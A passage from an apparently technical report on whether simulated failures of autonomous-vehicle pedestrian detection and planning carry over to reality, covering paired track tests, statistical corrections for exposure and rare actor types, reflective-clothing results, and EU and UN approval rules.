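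Comparing a costume with ordinary clothes works only if the model responds to ordinary people. ReCogDrive's edit effect for a standing pedestrian at two seconds was 0.4 points before retraining, so a costume could hardly reduce it further. If a model does not brake for anyone, a tester will find no difference between the costume and ordinary clothes, and might wrongly conclude that the model handles costumes well.

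The same actor can also pass one kind of test and fail another, as these cases show:

| Case | Recognition | Plan or driving |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 with an inserted pedestrian | Text usually mentions her | Most plans slow too little and hit her |
| PlanT 2.0 at a fully blocked road | Receives every object's true position | Often fails to stop; combined score falls by 69.5% |
| TransFuser++ with an unfamiliar obstacle | Draws no box, although the lidar data clearly shows the obstacle | Drives into it |
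| TransFuser++ with a car parked at an odd angle | Gets the car's orientation wrong | Sometimes still drives around it |

PlanT 2.0 is the clearest case of a system failing to act. It has no cameras or detector, so a failure to detect the obstacle can't explain its behaviour. TransFuser++'s failure begins when it doesn't detect the unfamiliar obstacle. A test that records only collisions would give both systems the same result.

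Scores for a single plan can also differ from the outcome of a complete drive. For example, suppose a vehicle is travelling at 6 metres per second towards a pedestrian 12 metres away. Its first plan brakes at only 1 m/s² and would need 18 metres to stop, so an open-loop test counts a collision. In a closed loop, the vehicle might make a new plan half a second later, brake at 3 m/s² and stop after about 8 metres in total, 4 metres short of the pedestrian. An open-loop test can also miss a collision if the first plan stops safely but a later one moves the vehicle forward while the pedestrian is still in the lane.

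It makes sense to record three things for each unusual actor and for the ordinary pedestrian in the paired scene: the distance at which the detector first reports the person, the change in the plan compared with the same scene without them, and the result of the complete drive. These measurements help the developer decide what to fix. If the detector reports a crouching child at 30 metres and the vehicle keeps going, more training images of crouching children are unlikely to help, but examples of braking might.

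## Whether simulated failures occur in reality

### False alarms and false confidence

Suppose a developer runs the same 1,000 scenes in a simulator and on a test track. Running that many on a track would be far too expensive, so the numbers below are invented to show what a complete comparison would contain.

| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fails in simulation** | 30 confirmed failures | 20 false alarms | 50 |
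| **Passes in simulation** | 10 cases of false confidence | 940 confirmed passes | 950 |
| **Total** | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The false alarm rate is the share of simulated failures that do not occur on the track, which is 20 of 50, or 40%. False alarms in this sense are different from a detector's false positives. The false confidence rate is the share of real failures that do not occur in the simulation, which is 10 of 40, or 25%.

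The simulator and the track agree on 970 of the 1,000 scenes, or 97%. This is only slightly higher than the 96% agreement that a useless simulator would reach by passing every scene, with a false confidence rate of 100%.

Some studies instead divide the ten cases of false confidence by the 950 simulated passes, which gives 1.1%. Developers can use the 1.1% to decide whether to trust a single pass, and the 25% to judge how many of the software's faults the simulator can find.

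Measuring the false alarm rate takes far fewer track tests than measuring false confidence, because the developer only has to replay the 50 simulated failures. To measure false confidence, the developer has to replay simulated passes, and 100 of them chosen at random would contain only about one real failure.

Simulated and real results can disagree even when the simulator is accurate. Suppose the vehicle stops so close to a child that small variations determine whether it hits her, and it does so in half of all real runs. A perfect simulator would also show a collision in half of its runs, so if the developer runs the scene once in simulation and once in reality, the results will disagree half the time. Developers can account for this by repeating borderline scenes in both and comparing how often the vehicle fails.

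### Four kinds of agreement

Because matched real tests are so expensive, researchers often measure something easier and treat it as evidence that simulated failures are real.

| What agrees | How researchers measure it | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| The images look alike | Statistical distance between simulated and real images | How the detector responds to them |
| A detector scores alike | Its miss rate or average precision on each set | Which people it misses |
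| Several detectors rank alike | Their order from best to worst on each set | Their scores, and which people they miss |
| The same scenes fail | The result for each matched pair of scenes | Results for scenes outside the set |

Only agreement on individual scenes shows that simulated failures occur in reality. The following invented example has three detectors and 100 real scenes, each with a simulated copy:

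| Detector | Misses in simulation | Misses in reality | Scenes missed in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 9 |

Each detector has the same miss rate in simulation and in reality, so the ranking is also the same. But the values in the last column are what chance alone would produce. Of detector B's 20 simulated misses, 16 don't occur in reality, and the simulation fails to show 16 of its 20 real misses. This could happen if B misses wheelchair users in the simulator because the chairs look wrong, and misses road workers on the street because of their vests. So detectors can rank in the same order on synthetic and real images, as Huang and Ramanan found, even if very few of the individual misses overlap.

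Realistic images don't solve the problem either. In the example camera from earlier sections, a child 30 metres away covers about 600 of the image's 1.44 million pixels, or 0.04%. If a renderer drew the street almost perfectly but the child badly, the average error over the whole image would still be small.

The same scenes can also fail in simulation and in reality even when the simulated images don't look realistic. If a vehicle can't stop in time for a child who runs out 5 metres ahead, even a crude simulator will show the collision. Lambertenghi and colleagues similarly say in their review that better images may leave the vehicle's behaviour unchanged, while a small timing error can change the result of a test near the braking limit.

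### Lifelike people in the wrong pose

Generative models can make a simulated street look more real, but they may also change the pedestrian. *BodyBridge* (Azer and Flohr, 2026) concerns models that turn video from the CARLA simulator into realistic video. Such a model usually receives a depth map, which gives the distance to every visible surface. The map does not fully determine which leg is which or which way a person is facing, so the model may generate a convincing pedestrian who faces the wrong way.

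To prevent this, they gave the model a second map, in which the colour of each point on a pedestrian identifies its place on a standard body. They then ran a pose estimator on the generated video and compared its results with the simulator's own skeleton. A joint counted as correct if its error was no more than half the length of the torso. For pedestrians within 15 metres, the share of correct joints rose from 66.6% with depth alone to 81.2% with both maps. Beyond 30 metres the measurement is not very informative, because the pose estimator placed only 12% of joints correctly even in the original simulator images.

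Azer and Flohr also tried training the body control on real video, for which they had only estimated poses. The pedestrians became more realistic and less accurate:

| Share of real video in training | Statistical distance from real pedestrians (lower is better) | Correct joints within 15 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 125.6 | 80.5% |
| 66% | 99.6 | 74.2% |
| 100% | 94.0 | 68.8% |

The version with the most realistic people also has the least accurate poses. This is a serious problem when the test is about pose. If a simulator specifies a crouching child and the model renders her standing, detecting her doesn't show whether the detector can recognize crouching children.

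Next, Azer and Flohr looked at whether accurate poses go with better detection on real images. They made nine sets of about 900 generated frames, with the same scenes and the same labelled boxes but different versions of the generator. They added each set to the training data of a detector, trained it six times, and tested it on the real KITTI street images. The sets with more accurate poses tended to give better detectors. The rank correlation was 0.81 for one measure of average precision and 0.86 for another, where 1 would mean an identical order. (These correlations and their p-values match what eight sets would give, not nine, so the calculation probably left one out.)

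The correlation is strong, but the best generated set barely changed the detector's average precision, and the others lowered it by 1.0 to 3.9 percentage points. So more accurate poses seem to have reduced the harm from adding generated images. Azer and Flohr describe the result as an association and do not claim causation.

The experiment measures how well a detector trained partly on generated people finds real ones. A safety tester instead needs to know whether a detector that misses a generated person would miss the same person on the street, and Azer and Flohr did not compare individual misses. Their method also relies on the SMPL body model, which they warn limits it for children and for atypical body shapes, clothing, carried objects and mobility aids.

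### The right answer for the wrong reason

A detector can also produce the same result in simulation and reality from different cues. It might detect a real child by the shape of her legs, but the composited version by the unnaturally sharp edge around her. If a parked car then hides her legs in both tests, the detector may still find the composited child but miss the real one, so the earlier agreement would have given the tester false confidence in the simulation.

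Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, tried to measure such differences. Their method works as follows:

1. They give a network an image and record its output, such as a steering value.
2. They gradually change the pixels until the output has shifted by a set amount, while keeping the changes as small as possible.
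3. They make a map of where the pixels changed. Large changes mark the parts of the image that most affect the output.
4. They do the same with a synthetic version of the scene and measure the difference between the two maps.

The three networks tested estimate the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. None of them detects pedestrians. The test images were 96 real KITTI frames that have matching frames in Virtual KITTI 2, a computer-generated copy of the same drives. Ten image generators each produced a synthetic version of every scene, which gave 96 × 10 × 3 = 2,880 comparisons.

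In 426 of these image pairs (15%), the synthetic image seemed faithful judging by its appearance and the network's output, but the network relied on different parts of the two images. In 60 further pairs from two other drives, the rank correlation between how closely the outputs agreed and how much the maps differed was between −0.07 and −0.02. Agreement between the outputs was therefore almost useless for judging whether the network had used the same evidence.

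The 15% does not measure the share of simulated passes that are unreliable, because Safaei and colleagues ranked the images against each other. An image could count as faithful because most of the others were worse. For the drivable area, the network's results on real and synthetic images overlapped by an average of only 0.38 to 0.58, depending on the generator, where 1 would mean identical results.

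The maps are also noisy. For steering and lane lines, a second way of making the maps ranked the generators differently, and such noise would weaken any correlation. However, when Safaei and colleagues deliberately built in a misleading cue, their method detected it even though the outputs agreed. It is unclear how common such problems are.

The same data show that image similarity can be a poor basis for choosing a generator. Of the ten generators, the one with the smallest average pixel error had the lowest agreement on the drivable area, 0.38. The one with the largest pixel error, whose images Safaei and colleagues classed as visual failures, had the highest agreement, 0.58. The two measures use different references, however. Pixel error compares the generated image with the Virtual KITTI frame, while agreement compares the network's output on the generated image with its output on the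 real photograph.

### Replaying simulated tests on a track

The most direct evidence comes from repeating simulated tests with a real vehicle. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this with a pedestrian dummy at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The driving software is now out of date, but the design is still a good model for comparing individual scenes.

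The researchers first drove around the site and used hundreds of gigabytes of lidar, camera and location data to build a detailed virtual copy. In the test, the vehicle turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian crossed at 1 metre per second and hesitated partway. The researchers varied when she started to walk, how far she got before hesitating, and how long she hesitated. A program drew random combinations of these values, ran the complete driving software in the simulator, and scored how close each run came to breaking a safety rule. The researchers then chose representative safe and unsafe cases and repeated them on the track.

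Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and in one of them the vehicle hit the dummy. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 6.7% were unsafe on the track. Cases that were unsafe in simulation were therefore about nine times as likely to be unsafe on the track, so the simulator was useful for choosing track tests.

These percentages are uncertain because they may come from small samples. The smallest counts that produce them are 5 of 8 and 14 of 15. If 5 of 8 simulated failures recurred, the 95% confidence interval for the recurrence rate is about 24% to 91%. Several track runs could also come from the same test case, which would make the evidence weaker than the same number of independent tests.

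The 6.7% may look reassuring, but simulated passes are usually far more common than simulated failures. Suppose a simulator runs 1,000 scenes, of which 900 pass and 100 fail, and the percentages from the track apply to all of them:

- 62.5% of the 100 simulated failures gives about 62 real failures.
- 6.7% of the 900 simulated passes gives 60 more.

The simulator would then show only about half of the real failures. This figure is an illustration, not an estimate, because Fremont and colleagues chose their track cases deliberately and the percentages may not hold for randomly chosen scenes.

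Some of the disagreement came from variation between runs. The vehicle and the pedestrian took paths that looked similar in simulation and on the track, but measures such as the smallest distance between the two differed. Repeated simulations of the same case also differed, because the driving software did not always respond in the same way. These differences were smaller than those between simulation and track.

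The experiment also favoured the simulator in two ways. First, the researchers had built a copy of the exact site of the real tests, which a developer can't do for every street. Second, the pedestrian was unusual only in her timing. A simulator that predicts the effect of a hesitation may still be wrong about the effect of a wheelchair or a costume, because those depend much more on how the sensors record the person.

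Later research has not settled the question for unusual pedestrians. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite two studies in which failures found in simulation transferred only partly to a physical vehicle, but both used small-scale cars. *ReactBench-AD* used real stationary vehicles to check its results and found that several driving models fail to brake for real obstacles, not only composited ones, but it did not include real pedestrians.

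### Recreating rendered scenes in a real car

Sorokin and Friedl's search program, described earlier, looked for rendered scenes that software for monitoring the inside of a car describes incorrectly. They recreated a random sample of 53 passing and failing scenes in a real vehicle, without putting anyone in danger, using three volunteers, a baby doll and objects such as a suitcase and a phone. This took up to six hours. Three people who had not worked on the project compared the rendered and real pictures and judged by majority vote that all 53 pairs showed the same scene.

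The researchers then gave both versions to a BMW prototype, which had to report 12 features, such as whether the driver was wearing a seat belt. They ran the prototype three times on each image and used the most frequent answer. For 89% of the features, the prototype was right in both versions or wrong in both.

This is better evidence than a similar overall score, because it compares the same feature in the same scene. But it is not the share of simulated failures that recur. Most of the agreement could come from features that are easy in both versions. For example, if the prototype got 93% of features right in each version and its errors were completely unrelated, it would still agree with itself on

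0.93² + 0.07² ≈ 87%

The result for whole scenes could also be much lower than 89%. Under Sorokin and Friedl's strictest rule, a scene fails if a single feature is wrong. With 12 features per scene, 11% disagreement means about 1.3 disagreements per scene on average. If these were spread at random, about 25% of scenes (0.89<sup>12</sup>) would have none. The disagreements probably cluster in difficult scenes, so the actual share is likely higher.

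Simulated and real results disagreed in only about 2% of cases for the driver's gender and emotion and the presence of a phone. Disagreement was more common for luggage partly hidden behind the front seats and for a seat belt worn over a black shirt. The researchers suggest that the black belt disappears against the shirt in the rendered image because the colours are so similar. A real camera may pick up differences in shine or texture that the renderer left out. Simulated failures therefore seem less trustworthy when they depend on an object's material than when they depend on its presence.

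Changing the style of the rendered images to look more like real ones raised the agreement by 2.6%. In preliminary trials, however, more powerful image generators sometimes moved the driver's arms or changed the camera's viewpoint. Sorokin and Friedl decided against using them because the expected answers might no longer match the images.

### What 235 studies measured

Lambertenghi and colleagues' review shows how rarely researchers check whether tests have the same outcome in simulation and reality. They searched for peer-reviewed studies from 2018 onwards that measure or try to reduce the reality gap in tests of automated driving. The 235 studies they found measured the following, with some studies in more than one row:

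| What the study measured | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception, such as image similarity or detection accuracy | 107 |
| Driving behaviour, such as speed or path | 96 |
| Vehicle motion, such as acceleration or steering | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions or near misses | 34 |
| No measurement reported | 23 |

Of the 34 studies of safety outcomes, 26 measured collisions, but only eight measured how often tests failed or a human had to take over. Even those eight may not report whether the same scenes failed in simulation and in reality.

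A simulator's errors affect a test in stages. For example, a badly rendered vest may lower the detector's confidence, which may delay braking, and the delay may turn a pass into a failure. To follow this chain, a study must measure more than one stage. In their review, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that 61 studies covered at least two of the first four rows in the table, nine covered at least three, and three covered all four. Measuring several stages does not prove that an error in one caused a change in the next, and Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how many studies had shown such a causal link.

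More than half of the studies (132) made a direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality, but the comparison could be just between two images, two speeds or two lidar scans. Fifty studies made the most complete kind of real comparison in the review, a reference test using physical vehicles or hardware with real surroundings, sensors and controls. Only 12 studies aimed to make pedestrians and other vulnerable road users more realistic, and only three tested systems for detecting them.

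The review covers only peer-reviewed work, and 80% of the studies released no code, data or other material, so companies may have better evidence that they have not published. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared collections of matched simulated and physical tests, with the complete two-by-two table for each, and separate results for routine scenes and those close to the limit. Tests of unusual pedestrians would also need a separate table for each kind of actor, because a simulator could be reliable for crouching people and useless for reflective clothing, and a combined table would hide the difference.

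### Reflective clothing as a test case

Reflective clothing is a good test for simulators because physical tests have found that it can make cars worse at avoiding pedestrians, which few people would expect. In autumn 2026 ADAC, the German motoring club, tested six cars with a child dummy. All six coped when the dummy wore dark clothing, but most failed to avoid it when it wore reflective clothing. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, had reported a similar problem in 2025 after driving three SUVs towards an adult dummy at night. Reflective material made automatic braking worse in two of the SUVs, while the third avoided the dummy in almost every run.

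The ADAC result is a physical version of the paired scenes described earlier, since each car faced both kinds of clothing. It shows that the clothing matters but doesn't explain why. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The strips are so bright that the camera image no longer shows the child's outline clearly.
- The outline is visible, but the detector has learned to associate bright reflective shapes with road signs or marker posts.
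- The radar measures the child, but the software does not brake because the camera has not confirmed that she is a person.

The third explanation could be true alongside either of the others. The radar signal should be similar for both outfits, so if a car with radar brakes for one and not the other, the difference probably arises in the camera data or in how the software combines the sensors. The manufacturer could narrow down the cause by checking the recorded camera images. If a person can easily see the child in them and the detector still misses her, exposure is unlikely to be the main cause.

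A simulator that drew the strips as light grey cloth would probably get the direction of the effect wrong, because light strips on dark clothes add contrast and would make the simulated child easier to detect. To predict the real failure, a simulator has to get a series of steps right.

It has to start with the brightness of the strips. With the camera 60 cm above the headlights, as in the earlier example, the angle between them is about one degree for a child 34 metres away. A plausible reflective strip might then have a brightness of 25 candelas per square metre for every lux of light that falls on it. For cloth that scatters light evenly, the corresponding figure is its reflectance divided by π:

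| Material | Calculation | Brightness per lux | Strip compared with this material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light grey cloth, reflectance 60% | 0.60 / π | 0.19 | 130 times as bright |
| Dark cloth, reflectance 5% | 0.05 / π | 0.016 | 1,600 times as bright |

Painting the strips grey would therefore make them about 130 times too dim at this distance. Simulating the rest of the approach requires measurements of the material at a range of angles and the shape of the headlight beam, since low beams put less light on a person's chest than on their legs.

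The camera model is just as important. An ordinary 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels. If the levels are proportional to the light and the exposure keeps the strip just within range, the dark cloth falls below the first level and appears black. If the exposure is long enough to put the cloth at level 20, the strip would need a level of about 31,000, so it appears solid white. Cameras made for cars usually combine several exposures to cover a wider range, then compress the result. The simulator has to reproduce this processing, including how quickly the exposure adapts when the strips come into view.

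Light scattered inside the lens could also hide the edge of the child's body, even where the camera has not reached its upper limit. If a thousandth of the strip's brightness spills onto nearby pixels, it adds about 1.6 times as much light as the camera receives from the dark cloth.

Finally, the tester needs the car's perception and braking software. Different detectors may respond differently to the same image, and cars differed in the physical tests. Researchers outside the manufacturer usually have no access to this software. They can use a simulator to show that an open-source detector has trouble with reflective strips, but this doesn't predict which production cars will hit the dummy.

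No published study appears to have shown that a simulator predicts these results. Of the 28 studies in Lambertenghi and colleagues' review that modelled sensor physics, half dealt with lidar and only six with cameras alone. The review did not list clothing among the research targets. Rendering retroreflective material is only a first step, because a detector can still respond differently to convincing simulated strips than to real ones.

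A fair test would require the simulator to predict whether each of the six cars stops with each outfit, which makes 12 results. A simulator that always predicts a stop would be right for all six cars with dark clothing, but for at most two with reflective clothing, since most of the cars failed there. It could therefore match up to eight of the 12 results (67%) without predicting a single failure. It is more useful to count how many of the reflective-clothing failures the simulator predicts, and to check whether it correctly identifies the cars that stop.

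Manufacturers are in the best position to run this test, because they have the software, the camera specifications and access to a track. They should record the simulator's predictions before the physical tests, so that they can't adjust it to match a known result. They should also test strip patterns and distances that they did not use to calibrate it. If the simulator correctly predicted which outfits cause a failure and at what distance, that would be good evidence for using it on other reflective clothing at night, but it would not show that the simulator is accurate for a wheelchair or a child in a dinosaur costume.

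## From simulated results to claims about road safety

### Weighting failures by exposure

Even a simulator that correctly predicted every physical test would not show how often a vehicle fails on the road, because the failure rate among actors chosen for their difficulty mostly reflects that choice. The rate on the road also depends on exposure, which is how often the vehicle meets each type of actor. With the types numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the overall failure rate is

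R = e₁p₁ + e₂p₂ + e₃p₃ + …

Here e is a type's share of all encounters with pedestrians, and p is the probability that the vehicle fails in such an encounter. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Type | Encounters per million | Probability of failure | Failures per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary walker | 995,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 19.9 |
| Wheelchair user | 4,990 | 1 in 500 | 10.0 |
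| Person in an inflatable costume | 10 | 1 in 2 | 5.0 |
| All types | 1,000,000 | | 34.9 |

The vehicle fails for half of the people in costumes, but they contribute only a quarter as much risk as ordinary walkers. If the tester ran 1,000 scenes of each of the three types, the vehicle would fail in about 502 of the 3,000, or 16.7%. That is nearly 5,000 times the failure rate on the road, which is 0.0035%.

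The total can also hide large differences in risk between types of pedestrian. In this example, a wheelchair user faces 100 times an ordinary walker's risk in each encounter, yet a developer who only wanted to reduce the total would work on ordinary walkers first. It makes sense to report the probability for each type next to the total.

Exposure is hard to measure. The nuScenes figures for wheelchair users, for example, count labelled frames from only two cities. Costumes are far more common in Cologne during carnival than on an ordinary day, so a yearly average would understate the risk during carnival. A developer might instead use its detector to count encounters in its fleet's recordings. But if the detector misses half the people in costumes, the count will be half the true number, so people need to check a random sample of recordings, including those in which the detector reported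 nobody.

### Importance sampling

A tester can concentrate on difficult actors and still estimate the road rate by weighting each result. In this method, called importance sampling, the weight of a scene is

weight = probability of the scene on the road / probability that the tester samples it

and the estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed scenes, divided by the number of all scenes.

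Take a test with 500 ordinary walkers and 500 wheelchair users, in which the detector misses 5 of the walkers and 100 of the wheelchair users. The raw miss rate is 10.5%. If wheelchair users make up 0.5% of real encounters, each walker has a weight of 0.995 / 0.5 = 1.99 and each wheelchair user a weight of 0.005 / 0.5 = 0.01. The weighted miss rate is

(5 × 1.99 + 100 × 0.01) / 1,000 ≈ 1.1%

The method works only if the tester knows both probabilities. An evolutionary search doesn't provide the second one, because the chance that it produces a particular scene depends on all the scenes it tried before. A tester can still use the search to find where failures occur, then draw a new random sample using known probabilities that favour those areas.

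Sampling a common type too rarely makes the estimate depend heavily on a few scenes. If only 5 of the 1,000 scenes contained ordinary walkers, each would have a weight of 199, and a single miss would raise the estimated miss rate by almost 20 percentage points. Weighting also can't correct for a type that the tester never samples.

### A test without failures

Software that passes every scene may still fail occasionally. The highest failure rate p that is still compatible with n independent passes at 95% confidence follows from the earlier formula for random sampling, with the chance of finding no failure set to 5%:

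(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

So after 3,000 independent costume scenes without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%.

This limit applies only inside the simulator, and only to the range of scenes the tester sampled from. If the tester sampled costumes only in daylight, the limit does not cover costumes at night.

The scenes also have to be independent. If a tester places ten costume models in 300 streets each and detection depends mainly on the costume, the test is closer to ten trials than to 3,000. Ten passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%. (The approximation 3 / n is slightly too high for such small numbers.) After failures are fixed, the tester needs to draw new scenes, because the developer has already adapted the software to the old ones.

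### Why road mileage is not enough

The same calculation is behind the main argument for simulation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets rules for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU. In a footnote it suggests an indicative limit of 10<sup>−7</sup> fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle stays below that limit, a developer would need

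3 / 10<sup>−7</sup> = 30 million hours

of driving without a single death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would take about five and a half years. At an average of 30 km/h it would cover 900 million kilometres, in line with the hundreds of millions that Lambertenghi and colleagues cite.

Large robotaxi fleets can eventually drive such distances, but only after deployment. The problem is much worse for rare kinds of pedestrians. To bound the failure rate for people in inflatable costumes at 0.1%, the developer needs 3,000 encounters with them. At a rate of 10 per million pedestrians, that requires 300 million pedestrian encounters on the road, whereas a simulator can produce 3,000 costume scenes in an afternoon.

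This is a strong argument that road driving can't provide all the evidence, but it doesn't show that a simulator can provide the rest, since a cheap test can still measure the wrong thing.

### Types that nobody has listed

The most serious objection to relying on simulation is that testers can only simulate what someone has thought of or recorded. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that surprises on real roads may be so numerous, and each so rare, that finding and fixing them one at a time never makes a vehicle safe enough.

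The Good-Turing estimate gives a rough measure of how much is missing. It puts the probability that the next encounter will be with a type not seen before at

number of types seen exactly once / number of encounters

If a developer has recorded 10,000 encounters and 40 types occurred only once, the estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is 40 / 10,000, or 0.4%. If we remove one encounter at random and treat it as the next one, its type will be missing from the remaining 9,999 only if it occurred once, which is true of 40 of the 10,000 encounters.

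Even an unseen share of 0.4% can add more failures than all the types in the exposure table combined. If the vehicle failed in 1% of encounters with unseen types, that would add 40 failures per million encounters, compared with 34.9 from the listed types.

The developer can also check how quickly the estimate falls with more driving. If 100,000 encounters still include 300 types seen only once, the probability of meeting a new type is 0.3%, so ten times as much driving has barely reduced it. Koopman warned about this pattern. If only five types had occurred once, the probability would be 0.005%, and the list of types would be close to complete for those streets.

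The estimate depends on how finely the developer divides types. For example, "person in a costume" may have occurred 30 times, but "person in a lobster costume" only once. The encounters must also come from the same places and seasons as the future driving, and the count omits any that nobody noticed.

A vehicle doesn't have to recognise an object to brake for it, which partly answers the objection. The model retrained in *ReactBench-AD*, for instance, also braked more often for animals. A developer can test this kind of generalisation by giving some actor types to a separate team and using them only in the final test. The failure rate on these types is some evidence about types nobody has listed. But someone had to think of the held-out types, so these types are probably less strange than the strangest things on the road.

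### Correcting the simulated rate with paired tests

Exposure weights and sampling limits don't correct for the simulator's own errors. For that, the developer needs some scenes that it has run both in simulation and in reality. The simplest correction is

corrected rate = simulated rate + (real rate in the pairs − simulated rate in the pairs)

Suppose 4% of 10,000 simulated scenes fail. The developer also runs 200 paired tests, and 7% of them fail in reality and 5% in simulation. The corrected rate is

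4% + (7% − 5%) = 6%

The correction assumes that the pairs were drawn at random from the same kinds of scene as the 10,000. If the developer chose them because they had failed in simulation, or because they were easy to stage, the two-point difference may not apply to the rest. The correction also assumes that the physical tests represent real road conditions. A dummy on a track may reflect radar differently from a person, and the corrected result would include that error.

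The 200 real tests limit the precision, however many simulations the developer adds. How much they limit it depends on whether the same scenes fail in both. The paired tests include 14 real failures and 10 simulated ones, and the table shows the result for different amounts of overlap:

| Scenes that fail in both | Corrected rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | ±2.0 points |
| 7 | 6% | ±3.1 points |
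| 0 | 6% | ±4.8 points |

The 200 real tests alone give an estimated failure rate of 7%, with a margin of ±3.5 points. Adding the simulations makes the estimate considerably more precise if all ten simulated failures recur in reality, but if none recurs, the corrected estimate is less precise than the one from real tests alone, even though the average rates are the same. Agreement on individual scenes therefore affects precision as well as trust.

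A method called control variates avoids this loss by using only part of the correction. Starting from the real tests, the estimate is

real rate in the pairs + c × (simulated rate − simulated rate in the pairs)

With c = 1 this is the same correction as before, but the developer chooses c according to how closely the paired results are related. If seven scenes fail in both simulation and the real tests, the best value is about 0.66, which gives an estimate of 6.3% with a margin of ±2.9 points. If no scenes fail in both, the best value is close to zero, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the real tests.

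*Sim2Val* (2025) applied control variates to automated driving and to four-legged robots. It reported that pairing real tests with simulated ones markedly reduced the number of real tests needed for a given level of confidence. For unusual pedestrians, the reduction would depend on how well the simulator reproduces each kind.

A few real tests cannot establish a very low failure rate, whichever version of the correction is used. If none of the 200 paired scenes fails in either setting, the correction is zero, but by the 3 / n rule the real failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, which is 750 times the rate for ordinary walkers in the exposure table.

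### What EU law requires of a simulator

The 2022 EU regulation covers fully automated vehicles in predefined areas or on predefined routes, and automated valet parking. Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence for approval, but the approval authority must also conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests.

Before the authority can rely on simulated results, the manufacturer has to show that the simulator is credible. The European Commission lists five properties to assess: what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and its operating conditions. The manufacturer documents all this in a "simulation handbook". In the table below, the left column summarises some of the requirements, and the right column adds examples of how they could apply to a wheelchair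 user:

| Requirement | Possible application |
|---|---|
| Explain the simulator's assumptions and limits | State that the lidar model treats the chair's thin tubing as solid |
| Trace each result to a version and set-up of the simulator | Record which chair model and renderer produced each miss |
| Find the inputs that affect the results most | Vary the chair's infrared reflectance and see whether detection changes |
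| Compare simulated and real results | Measure detection rate and the start of braking for a real chair on a track |
| Estimate the uncertainty and allow a safety margin for it | Demand earlier braking in simulation if real detections come later |

These requirements are sensible. The comparison with reality can cover how the vehicle behaves as well as how the images look. The regulation's suggested measures include detection rate, time to collision and the start of braking.

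However, the credibility rules set no numerical limit on how much simulated results may differ from real ones. The manufacturer chooses the measures and justifies the tolerance, and the authority assesses the documents and may run its own physical tests. The JRC, the Commission's research service, has published technical guidance on this assessment as an appendix to its interpretation of the regulation.

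The assessment is supposed to define an "envelope" within which the manufacturer can use the simulator. If a manufacturer has compared simulation and reality only for ordinary walkers, an authority could reasonably decide that pedestrians in reflective clothing lie outside the envelope. But the manufacturer might argue that its comparison also supports other clothing, because under the regulation the chosen scenarios should be sufficient for the simulator to perform in the same way beyond them. The regulation doesn't settle how different a pedestrian has to be before the manufacturer needs new evidence.

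### Unusual pedestrians in the EU rules

The regulation covers some unusual people and objects. Its list of what a vehicle may have to detect and respond to includes wheelchair users, debris and lost cargo. The vehicle also has to interact safely with road workers and emergency personnel. A list of example objects for building test scenarios includes animals and shopping carts. For valet parking, the regulation calls for special attention to children and prams.

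It also comes close to endorsing the kind of testing described earlier, stating that the parameters of critical scenarios should cover reasonably foreseeable values but "shouldn't be limited to values already observed" in databases. A manufacturer that simulated only the wheelchair users in its recordings would not be following that advice.

The minimum physical tests are much less varied. They require a "pedestrian target" that stands in the lane, crosses at 5 km/h, walks along the lane or swerves within it, but the target doesn't have to represent a child or a wheelchair user. The authority can add other scenarios, and the manufacturer has to show that the vehicle is also safe in untested conditions. So the law covers wheelchair users in principle, but the authority and the manufacturer decide whether to include a wheelchair in the track tests.

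In March 2026 the European Commission added requirements for valet parking and made unlimited production of vehicles with such systems possible. The small-series scheme had limited each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) introduces the "smallest relevant object", the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to. Testers place this object around the parked vehicle, behind curves and at the top and bottom of ramps, and the vehicle must stop for it or not set off.

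This is a useful test of body size, but it has two gaps. The manufacturer specifies the object, so a system that passes with a standing child may still miss a crawling toddler. The test also does not cover people who are unusual in ways other than size. The network in Zhang and colleagues' tests often missed wheelchair users, who are not especially small.

After approval, manufacturers must notify the authorities without delay of crashes that cause injury or serious damage, and report each year on other safety-related events, including newly identified scenarios. These reports could gradually reveal types of people or objects that nobody had listed, if the vehicle detected the encounter or a witness noticed it.

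### The UN regulation

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a UN body, adopted a regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) sent the draft of Regulation No. 185 to the countries that are party to the underlying agreement. They have six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do, so it can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

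The regulation requires a safety case and a safety management system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. According to AutoTechInsight's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*, manufacturers must also use credible test methods, which can include simulation, track tests and road tests.

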